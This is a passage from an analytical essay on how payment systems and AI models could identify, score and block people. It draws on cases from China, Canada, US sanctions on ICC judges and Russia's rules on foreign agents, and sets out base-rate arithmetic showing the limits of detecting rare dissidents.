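*How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) objects that the data covered only part of the population, so a customer whose purchases were unique in it might match someone outside it. The objection is fair when a researcher or thief has only some of the records. But the chance of such a match gives customers little protection from the operator of a payment rail, whose ledger covers everyone who uses it. A bigger ledger would contain more customers with matching purchases, though, so the operator might need to know a fifth or sixth purchase to identify someone.

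The method also works outside the laboratory. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how researchers found an Australian state politician's journeys in travel-card records without names. Three of his tweets would have been enough to identify them even if he had used an ordinary card.

Some systems separate names from payments, as the digital yuan's two data centres do. If each person's payments carry a code that stays the same, an official who can see only the payments could still identify someone by knowing a few things that person had bought. Banks don't need this method because they already know their customers' names.

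Gathering such facts used to take an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave the job to AI agents built on large language models. The agents received summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed, and searched the web to work out who had written the posts. They correctly identified 226 people (67%), and about 90% of the names they put forward were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. All 338 people had publicly linked their forum accounts to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

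An AI agent can get a merchant and a date from a post about last night's restaurant, and a few such posts could be enough to pick out one person's payments, although Lermen and colleagues didn't use payment records. At their cost of $1 to $4 per person, running an agent on 10 million people would cost $10 million to $40 million, which most governments could afford.

### Models trained on payments

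Payment companies now train general models on customers' histories and then adapt them to specific tasks. Visa trained one on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next purchase, according to *CADENCE* (2026). *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model improved detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's existing systems.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the banking app Revolut, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users. As well as payments, the events include what people did in the app and the messages they received. During training, the software hides parts of each history and the model learns to fill them in. Engineers can then adapt the model to predict who will default on a loan, which payments are fraudulent or who will open a marketing message. Each adaptation adjusts only 2–4%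 of the model's parameters and takes between 12 hours and a few days, so once the general model exists, a new kind of prediction needs little extra training.

A model that has already had general training may also need few examples to answer a new question. The payments company Ant International tested its own model on a Hong Kong business with only 732 confirmed cases of risky payments to learn from, as Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*. Using a tenth of those cases, or about 73, the model placed 28% of the risky payments among the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest. A model of the same design without general training placed only 10% there, even when it used all 732 cases.

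This result is worrying because a government might know a few dozen members of a banned group and want to find the rest. But card fraud leaves traces in payments. In one pattern that Han and colleagues describe, someone whose card is refused tries another card at the same shop, then another card and another device, and succeeds within two minutes. Members of a political group may leave no comparable trace unless they pay for something together.

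Ant's model also works fast enough to block a payment. The whole process, from fetching the payer's history to the final decision, has to finish within 250 milliseconds. In the first eight weeks of a live test in 2026, the 0.5% of payments the model scored as riskiest included about 30% of those that turned out to be risky, compared with 7% for an older model, though most risky payments still fell outside that group. In a separate offline test, the model's average precision (roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over different thresholds) was 3.9%.

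### From a record to a refused payment

A government looking for the organisers of an illegal strike could get from payment records to a refused train ticket in five steps.

1. **Link identities.** Software joins each person's accounts, cards, wallets and phone number.
2. **Build a network.** It maps who pays whom. Twelve workers who each send $20 to the same colleague may be filling a strike fund or buying a leaving present.
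3. **Score.** A model rates how closely each person resembles known organisers.
4. **Review.** An official or another model examines everyone who scores above a threshold.
5. **Act.** The operator adds the chosen people to a list like `BLOCKED` in the food-grant example, and the authorisation function refuses their payments.

Revolut's model did 47% worse than the company's existing system at detecting money laundering, which Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute largely to the model processing each person's history separately. Launderers move money through chains of accounts that may look ordinary one at a time. Analysing the links between accounts can help expose these chains, but it also spreads suspicion to people who have done nothing wrong. If an organiser's sister pays his rent, the payment may raise her risk score.

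### Aurora and Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has run two experiments, both using artificial data, on how much a wider view of payments helps detect money laundering. Project Aurora, which BIS (2023) summarises, compared banks working alone with banks that pooled information nationally or across borders. The data covered six countries, 29 institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. Banks that pooled information detected three times as much money laundering as separate banks using fixed rules, with up to 80% fewer false positives. Some of this gain probably came from replacing the rules with machine learning.

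BIS's *Project Hertha*, carried out with the Bank of England, gave simulated banks and the payment system the same kind of model and found a smaller gain. It simulated a year of British payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. The eight banks had full information about their own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and codes for the payer and payee.

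When each could flag 1% of accounts, the banks found 44% of the illicit ones and the payment system found 39%. Together they found 49%, an improvement of 12%. For laundering patterns missing from the training data, the improvement was 26%. BIS sees the payment system's performance as good news for privacy because it needed no names. But it also means that whoever runs the ledger could pick out accounts even if names were hidden from them, though they would need someone else to attach the names.

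Hertha's models depended heavily on confirmed past cases. Without those cases, the payment system found only 6% of illicit accounts, and more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. A government that has prosecuted its opponents has past cases to train on, but if some of those people were innocent, the model will learn to flag others like them.

The operator also had to choose between catching more accounts and making fewer mistakes. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong, but when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% were wrong. In this data, one account in a hundred was illicit, and people whom a government wants to stop for political reasons could be far rarer.

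### A thousand targets among ten million adults

Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are targets, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That is much better than anything Hertha achieved.

```
true flags  =     1,000 × 99%  =     990
false flags = 9,999,000 ×  1%  =  99,990
share right = 990 / (990 + 99,990) = about 1%
```

About 99 out of every 100 flagged people are innocent. If officials spent an hour on each case, they would need about 50 working years to review them all.

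Fifty reviewers could finish this work in a year, and a country of this size could easily hire them. The workload protects people much better if the detector scores every payment and officials have to check each flag. If each adult made one payment a day and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those payments, it would produce about 100,000 false flags daily. Reviewing those at an hour each would take 12,500 people working eight hours a day.

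The government could have another AI review the flags. If this reviewer had the same error rates as the first detector and made its mistakes independently, about 980 targets and 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged, so nearly half the flags would be right. A third independent AI would leave about 970 targets and only ten innocent people. On these assumptions, the government could get an accurate list with hardly any staff.

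### When both reviewers make the same mistake

Independence means that a person wrongly flagged by the first detector is no likelier than anyone else to fool the second. This is implausible if both models use the same payments. The sister who pays an organiser's rent looks suspicious to both, because the payments don't show that she is his sister or that she opposes the strike. The results get much worse as the second reviewer repeats more of the first one's mistakes:

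| False flags the second review confirms | Targets left | Innocent people left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 980 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 980 | 10,000 | 8.9% |
| 50% | 980 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% (the same mistakes) | 990 | 99,990 | 1.0% |

Adding a third model of the same kind would hardly help. The government would also struggle to find out which row applied to it, because it would have to know who in a large sample of flagged people had been flagged correctly, and it uses the detector because it lacks that information.

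New evidence would help more than another opinion on the same payments. An AI agent could look up what each flagged person had posted online, which might show that the woman paying the rent is the organiser's sister. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, checking all 100,980 flags would cost about $100,000 to $400,000. Their agents were identifying people, though, which is a different task from judging someone's loyalties. There may be no reliable evidence of those loyalties, for example when someone has never told anyone about their plans and so has left nothing online to check.

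### Whether a human reviewer helps

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) list the lack of a human in the loop, mass data collection, opaque models and automated decisions among the features that make AI surveillance politically dangerous. Their examples include a police platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints to flag "risky" people. They argue that democracies are also at risk because security exemptions and commercial secrecy weaken oversight. Courts may rule on a system only months after the authorities start using it.

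Much of the evidence consists of brief examples, and none of it concerns blocked payments. But the worry about speed applies to payments too. When a system has a quarter of a second to approve or refuse a payment, an official has no time to review it, so any human review has to happen before the person goes on a list or after the refusal.

Having an official review an AI tool's predictions may not achieve much. Zalnieriute and Bednarz's *AI at the Intersection of Money and Power* summarises an argument by the legal scholar Tatiana Cutts that opaque tools hide the reasons for a prediction, so the person in charge can't judge how much weight it deserves. An official who sees only that someone scored 0.97 must either trust the number or start an investigation from scratch. BIS recognises the problem in Hertha and suggests telling investigators which amounts, timings or counterparties raised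 the score. An official could then at least ask about a specific payment, such as rent paid by the person's sister.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop privacy protections, reliable explanations and tools that let people confuse surveillance. They consider the objection that the state will always win such an arms race, and reply that even a partial loss of accuracy makes repression require more resources. The worked example supports this, since countermeasures that raised the false-flag rate from 1% to 2% would increase human review from 50 working years to 100. But this only helps if the government reviews the flags.

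### Backlash or blind spots

A government can't avoid error by changing the threshold at which it acts. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Journal of Democracy), Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. With a low threshold, the government punishes many innocent people and may provoke a backlash, while with a high one it misses real opponents. Citizens also learn what the system flags and avoid doing it, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

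The share of flags that are right depends on the false-flag rate. If a better model cut that rate from 1% to 0.01%, about half the flags in the example would be right. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they conclude that better AI cannot solve the problem and that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The lasting difficulty is that payment records may not contain the information needed to predict who will protest. If a future protester and a neighbour who will stay at home buy the same groceries and train tickets, no model can use those purchases to tell them apart.

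Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's health codes, which decided during the COVID-19 pandemic whether people could travel, enter public places or even leave home. The system turned a complicated medical question into a colour, usually green, yellow or red. Some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a Chinese news report from March 2020 that traced some of these quarantines to errors in a phone company's location data.

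In November 2022 protests broke out in several cities, and on 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this swing from overly strict control to sudden relaxation "threshold whiplash". False positives were only part of the cause. Lockdowns also confined huge numbers of healthy people whom no system had misidentified, and by then people had lived under the strict policy for nearly three years.

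### A ruler who doesn't mind mistakes

A ruler might also welcome some false positives, since people who fear being flagged by mistake may take extra care to look loyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that rulers benefit when people overestimate what AI can do and censor themselves, but they argue that this obedience is brittle. People who pretend to be loyal hide their anger, so the ruler doesn't know how much of it there is, and fear can turn into anger once the system's mistakes become well known.

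The worked example makes the ruler's position look stronger than acknowledged. An innocent person has a 1% chance of being flagged, while someone who joins the targeted group has a 99% chance. Joining is therefore very risky, even though almost everyone flagged is innocent. If the authorities block everyone flagged without checking, they block about 100,000 innocent people, but the other 99% of the population still have a strong reason to obey.

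That incentive weakens as the detector makes more mistakes. If the ruler lowered the threshold until it flagged 30% of innocent people, joining the opposition would raise a person's risk only about threefold, and nearly a third of the country would have a grievance. The economy would also suffer, because blocked people can't shop or pay their employees. The ruler might be able to manage if 1% of innocent people were flagged, but probably not if 30% were. It also matters who is wrongly flagged, since a ruler can more easily ignore 100,000 poor villagers than 1,000 army officers.

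### Targets who are already on record

The threshold problem disappears if the government doesn't need to predict anything. An operator who wants to punish everyone who donated to a charity can search the ledger for payments to its account. Some names will still be wrong, for instance when someone borrowed a card, but the result won't contain a hundred innocent people for every donor. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly say that AI is much more reliable at identifying known suspects than at finding unknown ones among millions of ordinary citizens.

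In 2022, customers of rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings, and some planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' health codes red to stop them. A bank's records list its depositors, so nobody had to predict who might be angry.

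## What China's social credit system shows

China's social credit system also works mainly from lists of people already on record. There is still no national score for individuals, although many people imagine that AI watches every citizen and scores their behaviour, and that people with low scores can't travel or find work. World Politics Review's *Why China's 'Orwellian' Social Credit Scheme Enjoys Domestic Support* reports that Mike Pence, then US vice-president, called the idea "Orwellian" and that journalists compared it to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. It also quotes the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, who wrote that the authorities were not, "at least not yet", giving people a single score that would determine every aspect of their lives.

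The name "social credit" covers four separate things: the courts' list of people who disobey judgments, regulators' blacklists, local governments' point schemes and companies' own scores. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese laws, traces much of the confusion to reports that mixed up a company's customer score with the government's plans. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that most of the official documents dealt with companies and that much of the work was low-tech.

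### Points in Rongcheng, perks from Ant

Sesame Credit, the best-known commercial score, belongs to Ant, the company behind Alipay. Users who sign up get a score between 350 and 950, and a high score can let them skip the deposit on a rental. A low score carries no legal penalty.

Rongcheng, a small coastal city in Shandong province, came closer to the popular picture of social credit. Residents started with 1,000 points, and officials added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for things like traffic offences. The total put each resident in a band from AAA down to D. The scoring depended on local officials noticing and recording what people did.

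By 2018, 43 city governments had social credit pilot schemes, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford University's SCCEI. Most shared records between offices and made little use of advanced algorithms. Penalties could include losing access to trains, hotels, good schools, government jobs or loans.

The same summary reports that at least ten local governments had written penalties for protesters or petitioners (people who take complaints to higher officials) into their schemes. It concludes that repression of dissidents through local schemes is common. The count doesn't measure how often officials used those rules or against how many people. Still, the rules show that some local governments wanted a tool against critics and could build one without AI.

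### How a debtor gets on the court list

The court list affects people's lives much more. Suppose a builder loses a lawsuit over a loan of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and doesn't pay. The lender asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court orders the builder to pay and to declare his assets, and it searches official and bank records for his property.

The court can list the builder as a "dishonest" debtor if he has money and refuses to pay. If he really has nothing, he should stay off the list, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025*, a guide for lawyers, gives other grounds for listing, such as hiding assets, using false documents or threatening the court.

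The Supreme People's Court put the list online in 2013. It shows each debtor's name and part of their identity card number, according to Cao's *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (2026). The court also works with the transport authorities to stop listed people from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Passengers have to book under their identity numbers, so a booking system can check the builder's number against the list and refuse the sale. He can still take a slow train. Dai's *Life as one of China's 13 million 'deadbeats' means slow trains* describes a listed debtor who spent more than 30 hours travelling to Chongqing, a journey that takes about three hours by air.

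The builder can get off the list by paying in full, or by agreeing a settlement with the lender and carrying it out. Rules the court revised in 2017 gave judges three working days after that to remove the name. For misconduct such as hiding assets, the rules set a two-year term on the list, which judges could extend in serious cases. Debtors who thought the listing was a mistake could ask the court that listed them to correct it, and then go to the next higher court, but they stayed on the list in the meantime.

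A poor debtor who stays off the list can still face restrictions. Courts keep a separate list of people whose assets don't cover their debts. Chambers reports that these people are barred from travelling first class, staying at expensive hotels or buying property.

### What the refusals achieved

By May 2018, courts had listed 10.59 million people and companies, and the ban had stopped 11.22 million attempts to fly and 4.27 million rail journeys, according to court figures in China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). After a judge's decision, the booking systems refuse every ticket without another human decision. The figures are strong evidence for part of premise 1, because they show that automatic refusal before a purchase can work across a whole country.

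The refusal comes from the seller, however, so it doesn't require any control over money. It works for trains and planes because there are few booking systems and all of them check identity. Most shops don't ask for an identity card, so a government that wanted to stop someone from buying bread would need another method, most obviously control over payments.

According to the headline, the list made about 2.5 million people obey the courts, nearly a quarter of those listed. Some of them would presumably have paid anyway, and the figures include no comparison with similar debtors the courts didn't list.

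Debtors can also get around the restrictions. Cao describes a man named Gu, from Jiangsu province, whose bank account the court had frozen. He linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. Despite the ban, he bought plane and high-speed rail tickets, made 25 trips abroad and visited expensive massage parlours. The court later convicted him. Chinese courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to comply with judgments in 2025, so they still rely on ordinary punishment when automatic refusal fails.

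The list grew during the pandemic from 5.7 million people in early 2020 to 8.54 million in December 2023, or about 1% of the labour force, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's 8.54 Million Credit Defaulters Hit Pandemic High*. In 2024 courts added 2.457 million entries, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and cleared 2.821 million, according to court data republished by the trading app Webull. The list should therefore have shrunk by about 364,000, to roughly 8.2 million. Larger totals, such as Dai's 13 million, probably count everyone the courts had ever listed.

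The Supreme People's Court reported a further fall of 5.2% in 2025 but didn't make clear whether it meant the whole list or only new names. If it meant the whole list, a little under 8 million people remained on it. The court's latest figures, in *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026), show that new listings from January to September 2026 were down 1.04% on the same months of 2025, but the court gave no total. It attributes the trend partly to judges distinguishing people who won't pay from people who can't.

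### Frozen accounts and the digital yuan

Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026* (2026) reports that the court can also freeze the bank and payment platform accounts of people who refuse to comply with enforcement orders. Like any bank freeze, this doesn't require programmable money. Gu's case shows how the freeze can fail when relatives lend their cards.

There seems to be no documented link between the court list and the digital yuan. Neither the court's 2026 work report nor the new national rules on clearing credit records mention the currency. This is weak evidence that no link exists, since agencies could share the list without announcing it. The courts already work with more than ten agencies, including the central bank, to find debtors and their assets. The central bank also published draft rules for its own blacklist in May 2026, according to a Chinese broker's weekly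 economic report. A court could presumably freeze a digital yuan wallet as it freezes a bank account, but blocking particular purchases would require a new rule in the payment system.

### Narrower penalties, more blacklists

Since December 2020 the central government has tried to limit what officials can do in the name of social credit, and it updated the rules in 2025 and 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, lists 14 permitted measures, including limits on spending, jobs, foreign travel and schooling. Agencies may not impose penalties outside the list unless a law or a central policy document allows them, according to the NDRC's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025).

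A companion catalogue lists 13 kinds of information that may go into credit records, with the same exception, according to the NDRC's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明* (2025). New editions replaced both documents in April 2026, again with 13 kinds of information and 14 measures.

These limits should protect people from a city government that wants to deduct points for attending a protest, but they offer much less protection from the national leadership, which can add a penalty by issuing a policy document. For premise 5, about whether limits hold, this exception matters more than the length of the list.

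The NDRC's credit repair measures, in force since 1 April 2026, say how companies and people can clear their records. They sort misconduct into three grades:

| Grade | How long the record stays public |
|---|---|
| Minor | Normally not published; three months at most |
| Ordinary | Three months to one year |
| Serious | One to three years |

After the minimum publication period, someone who has put the matter right can apply to have the record hidden and the penalties lifted. Publication stops automatically after the maximum period. The national credit website should not normally publish individuals' records. The measures don't mention the court list.

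The agency that made a record decides whether to clear it and handles objections to that decision. If a company challenges a penalty in court, the record normally stays public until the case ends. Clearing a record, or "repairing" it, changes its status from "unrepaired" to "repaired" but leaves the history in place, as the state-run newspaper Economic Daily explained in October 2026. A later government could therefore search for everyone who had ever had a record.

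Meanwhile, regulators have added or revised their own blacklists. Under rules that took effect in October 2026, the financial regulator blacklists severe violators for three years, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). The market regulator revised its list in July.

The tax blacklist is small compared with the court's. *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (Liu, 2026) reports that tax officials removed 12,028 taxpayers from it in the first nine months of 2026. Only 1,219 of them came off early, after paying a total of 1.355 billion yuan, an average of about 1.1 million yuan ($167,000) each. Companies that clear their records this way can again bid for contracts and borrow normally.

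The closest thing China has to a unified national rating also concerns companies. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to set common rules for rating them, meant to help small firms get loans.

### What people know about it

Surveys have found that most Chinese people approve of social credit. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found the strongest approval among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. These people have more to gain from perks such as renting a car without a deposit. Many respondents also saw the schemes as protection against fraud and careless companies, and 76% said a lack of trust was a problem in Chinese society, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

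People might approve of a system because they know only its harmless uses. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested this on 750 students at three universities. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, and another read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both and a fourth about neither.

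Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12%, or a little under one point, while learning about the drunk driver didn't raise it. Support fell more among students who got their information only from state media, which makes sense given how rarely those media mention repression. Xu and colleagues examined 646 state media reports on social credit and found that 2.8% were at all negative. Only one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

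The students attended elite universities, so their answers may not represent the country, and some may have been reluctant to criticise the government in a survey. Even so, the experiment suggests that the high approval in other surveys isn't informed consent. It also suggests that learning about repression would reduce support but not eliminate it, since the students who read about it still rated the system well above the middle of the scale.

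### Red codes in Henan

The clearest case of officials turning a Chinese control system to a new use involves health codes, which are separate from social credit. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan shut down their online services and then stopped withdrawals at the counter too. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings, and in June many found that their health codes had turned red.

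Two officials made the decision, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Feng Xianbin ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic control centre, and Zhang Linlin was his deputy. They asked two other officials and a deputy manager of the city's data company to make depositors' codes turn red when scanned in Henan. The 1,317 people who got red codes included 446 who had already arrived in the province and 871 who were elsewhere.

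Five people were enough to restrict the movements of more than a thousand, which supports premise 4. They needed a list of names and access to the software, but no AI. The software had been built for an emergency, and nearly everyone already had to use it.

The restriction also affected people it wasn't aimed at. A depositor in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives registered at her address had turned red too (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*). Another depositor, in Qingdao, said her local code turned red although she hadn't left home.

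Depositors exposed the scheme by complaining online and to journalists. The codes of the Zhengzhou depositor and her relatives turned green on 14 June, after heavy press coverage that day. The city's disciplinary authorities opened an investigation that week and announced the results on 22 June. Feng lost his party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received formal demerits.

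The punishments were disciplinary, not criminal, and the announcement didn't explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. On 8 July Yicai's Feng Hao (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, reported new red codes among the depositors, so the punishments had not reliably ended the problem.

The depositors had two advantages that the victims of a payment block might lack. First, a red code was supposed to mean a risk of infection, so healthy people who had followed the rules knew that something was wrong, and hundreds of them could compare their experiences. A failed payment could look like a technical fault. Second, the people responsible were city officials acting without authorisation, and other authorities were willing to punish them. If the order had come from the national leadership, the depositors would have had no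 higher authority to complain to, and censors could have kept the story out of the press.

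## Being cut off from payments, and the alternatives that remain

A blocked payment does much less harm if the person can pay some other way. Premise 3 is that the targets have no adequate exit, meaning no other way to earn, save and pay. Canada, the United States and Russia have recently cut people off from ordinary money without using a digital currency, and these cases show which alternatives remained.

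### Canada's eight-day freeze

On 14 February 2022 the Canadian government declared a public order emergency after protesters against COVID-19 rules parked hundreds of vehicles in central Ottawa and others blocked border crossings. It was the first use of the Emergencies Act since Parliament passed it in 1988, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). An order the next day required banks to stop dealing with the property of any "designated person", meaning anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, in the banned protests.

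No judge had to approve a freeze under Canada's emergency order of February 2022. The police gave banks the names of people involved in the protests, but banks could also identify customers on their own, and the order protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The freezes covered joint accounts, so they could also affect people who had stayed at home. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, so freezes under the order lasted about eight days at most.

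A public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had been entitled to declare the emergency. Rouleau accepted the case for freezing accounts but criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen once they had left the protest.

The courts have so far ruled against the government, first in the Federal Court in January 2024 and then on appeal on 16 January 2026. The Federal Court of Appeal found in *2026 FCA 6* (2026) that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency or that existing laws couldn't deal with the protests. It also found that the economic order breached the right against unreasonable searches, because it made banks disclose what they held for suspected protesters without a warrant. This part of the ruling is about searches, so it leaves some doubt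 about whether a better-drafted order could freeze accounts without a judge's approval.

The government appealed. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that a spokesperson for the justice minister said the government wanted to keep the tools it needed against threats to public order. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case, along with cross-appeals from two civil-liberties groups. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* lists filing deadlines running to May 2027 and no hearing date yet. People who lost the use of their money for a week will have waited more than five years for a final ruling.

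Most people can get through a week on cash, a credit card from another bank or help from a friend. It is hard to tell how many of the Ottawa protesters went home because of the bank account freezes, since the police cleared the city centre during the same week.

### Judges without credit cards

US sanctions have no fixed end date. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and genocide. The United States is not a member and objects to the court investigating Americans or citizens of its allies. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people who took part in such investigations. By the end of that year his administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, and in August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

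The sanctions forbid American people and companies to provide services to anyone on the list. Visa and Mastercard are American, so this affects cards from European banks too. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost said in The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025), "You immediately lose your credit cards." Amazon's voice assistant also stopped working for her, and she had difficulty ordering a taxi through Uber or booking a hotel.

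The Slovenian judge Beti Hohler lost her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight. She told European legislators that the day after the United States sanctioned her, a European bank she had used for decades said it would close her account, and it did so within days. In *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*, an article on the website Justice Info, she also describes banks rejecting euro payments between European banks, with no American company involved. She said that a bank card that works one day may not work the next.

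The sanctions didn't legally require all of this. Banks often refuse more payments than they have to because they fear American penalties, which is known as over-compliance. Prost tried to send money from the Netherlands to Britain as a wedding present for a young couple. In December 2025 the money had been missing for weeks, and a year later she said it had been blocked. Britain has publicly condemned the sanctions, but Novara Media's *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (2026) reports that, by her account, the government answered that this was a decision for private industry.

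Prost called each of these problems a small annoyance but said that together they were "paralysing". Even payments that go through are a burden, because she has to wonder before each transfer whether it will work, as she told Al Jazeera in an interview reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post as *ICC judge Kimberly Prost tries war crimes* (2026).

The sanctioned judges still have their jobs and can presumably still buy food in The Hague with cash. The French judge Nicolas Guillou, 50, said he could manage because he remembered living without online services in the 1990s. For a 25-year-old whose whole life is online, he said, the same sanctions would be "a true civil death". Corlin (2026) also reports in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* that Guillou wants the EU to build its own payment services, including the digital euro.

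The European Central Bank makes a similar case for a public alternative to foreign card companies. A digital euro would help the judges only if its operator ignored foreign sanctions. Whether it would is still in dispute, and talks on the digital euro law broke off over this on 19 November, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026).

How much help the judges get depends partly on their nationality. The law professor Kai Ambos told Justice Info that France and Canada might protect their judges to some extent, while weaker countries could not. Americans who work with the court have done best. Two American law professors won a court order that stops the US government from applying the sanctions to them. They won on free-speech grounds, which foreign judges would find hard to use.

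On 9 October 2026 the United States added the court itself to its sanctions list. From 7 April 2027 it will punish companies that provide services to the court, as van den Berg (2026) reported in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. This could affect the judges' salaries, because the court can't easily pay its staff without a bank. Amnesty International USA (2026), in *EU*, calls on the EU to give the court access to the European Central Bank and other public banking. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, wants the European Commission to use its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions, before the court's temporary licence runs out.

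### Russia's locked accounts

Russia blocks access to some kinds of income for "foreign agents", people and organisations that its Justice Ministry has registered because it considers them to be under foreign influence. They include many journalists. Since 1 March 2025, they have had to use a special rouble account to receive income from creative work, bank interest, dividends, and the sale or rent of homes and vehicles, according to *Russia preps to block income of ‘foreign agent’ journalists* (2025), by CPJ, a press-freedom group in New York.

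The owner can't withdraw the money until the ministry takes them off the register, though the state can take fines from the account. IPI, another press-freedom group, says the ministry has hardly ever removed anyone. Meduza's *Russia plans to bar ‘foreign agents’ from transferring real estate* (2026) explains that if a foreign agent doesn't open an account, whoever owes them the money must open one. A tenant or publisher therefore has to help enforce the rule.

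CPJ and Meduza do not list ordinary wages among the kinds of income the rule covers. A novelist on the register who also works in a warehouse could presumably spend the warehouse pay but not the royalties. The rule is therefore harsh for people who live on writing or rent and fairly mild for others.

Many of those targeted have found ways to avoid the restrictions. The exiled staff of Novaya Gazeta Europe, in Latvia, receive their pay in Western bank accounts, so the rule affects them mainly if they own property in Russia. Others have transferred their homes to relatives through a deed of gift or a prenuptial agreement. Fines haven't worked well either. By one count, foreign agents paid only 4 million of the 25.8 million roubles in fines that courts imposed in 2023 and the first half of 2024. But Nadezhda Prusenkova, who heads the press department of the Moscow newspaper Novaya Gazeta, estimated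 that about half of the journalists on the register still live in Russia, where the state can reach them more easily.

The government is trying to remove these alternatives. The deputy justice minister wants to require a notary to handle all of a foreign agent's transactions and to ban foreign agents from giving away property. A law signed in June 2026 requires banks to answer the ministry's questions about foreign agents' finances within three days. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that the law also covers people who might be added to the register.

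In November 2026 the ministry set out what banks would have to hand over. The magazine Profile (2026) lists senders' names, the purpose of each payment, and numbers that identify the phones and computers used. It says the order takes effect on 24 December, but the news site RBC (2026) called it a draft. Either way, a reader who sends a journalist 500 roubles could end up in the ministry's files, and some readers will stop sending money for that reason.

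### How much a controller can threaten

These cases suggest a simple model. The most that the controller of a payment rail can take from someone each month is the income that flows through the rail, minus whatever the person can recover elsewhere:

```
largest monthly loss = income through the rail - amount recovered elsewhere
```

Suppose a Russian journalist earns the equivalent of 2,000 a month, with 1,400 from wages and 600 from renting out a flat. If the state controls only the rent, which is 30% of the income, freezing it costs the journalist at most 600 a month. If the tenant secretly pays 400 of the rent in cash to the journalist's cousin, the loss falls to 200.

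A restriction on spending costs people less than a complete block if they can resell what they buy. Suppose the state controls all 2,000 and lets the journalist spend it only on food and household goods. Reselling all those goods at a 20% discount would bring in 1,600, so the restriction costs the journalist at most 400. A journalist who would have spent 1,200 on these goods anyway needs to resell only 800 worth and loses 160.

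| Monthly income of 2,000 | Income controlled | Recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent blocked, no way round it | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Rent blocked, cousin collects part of it | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| All income restricted, goods resold at a 20% discount | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| All income blocked, no way round it | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

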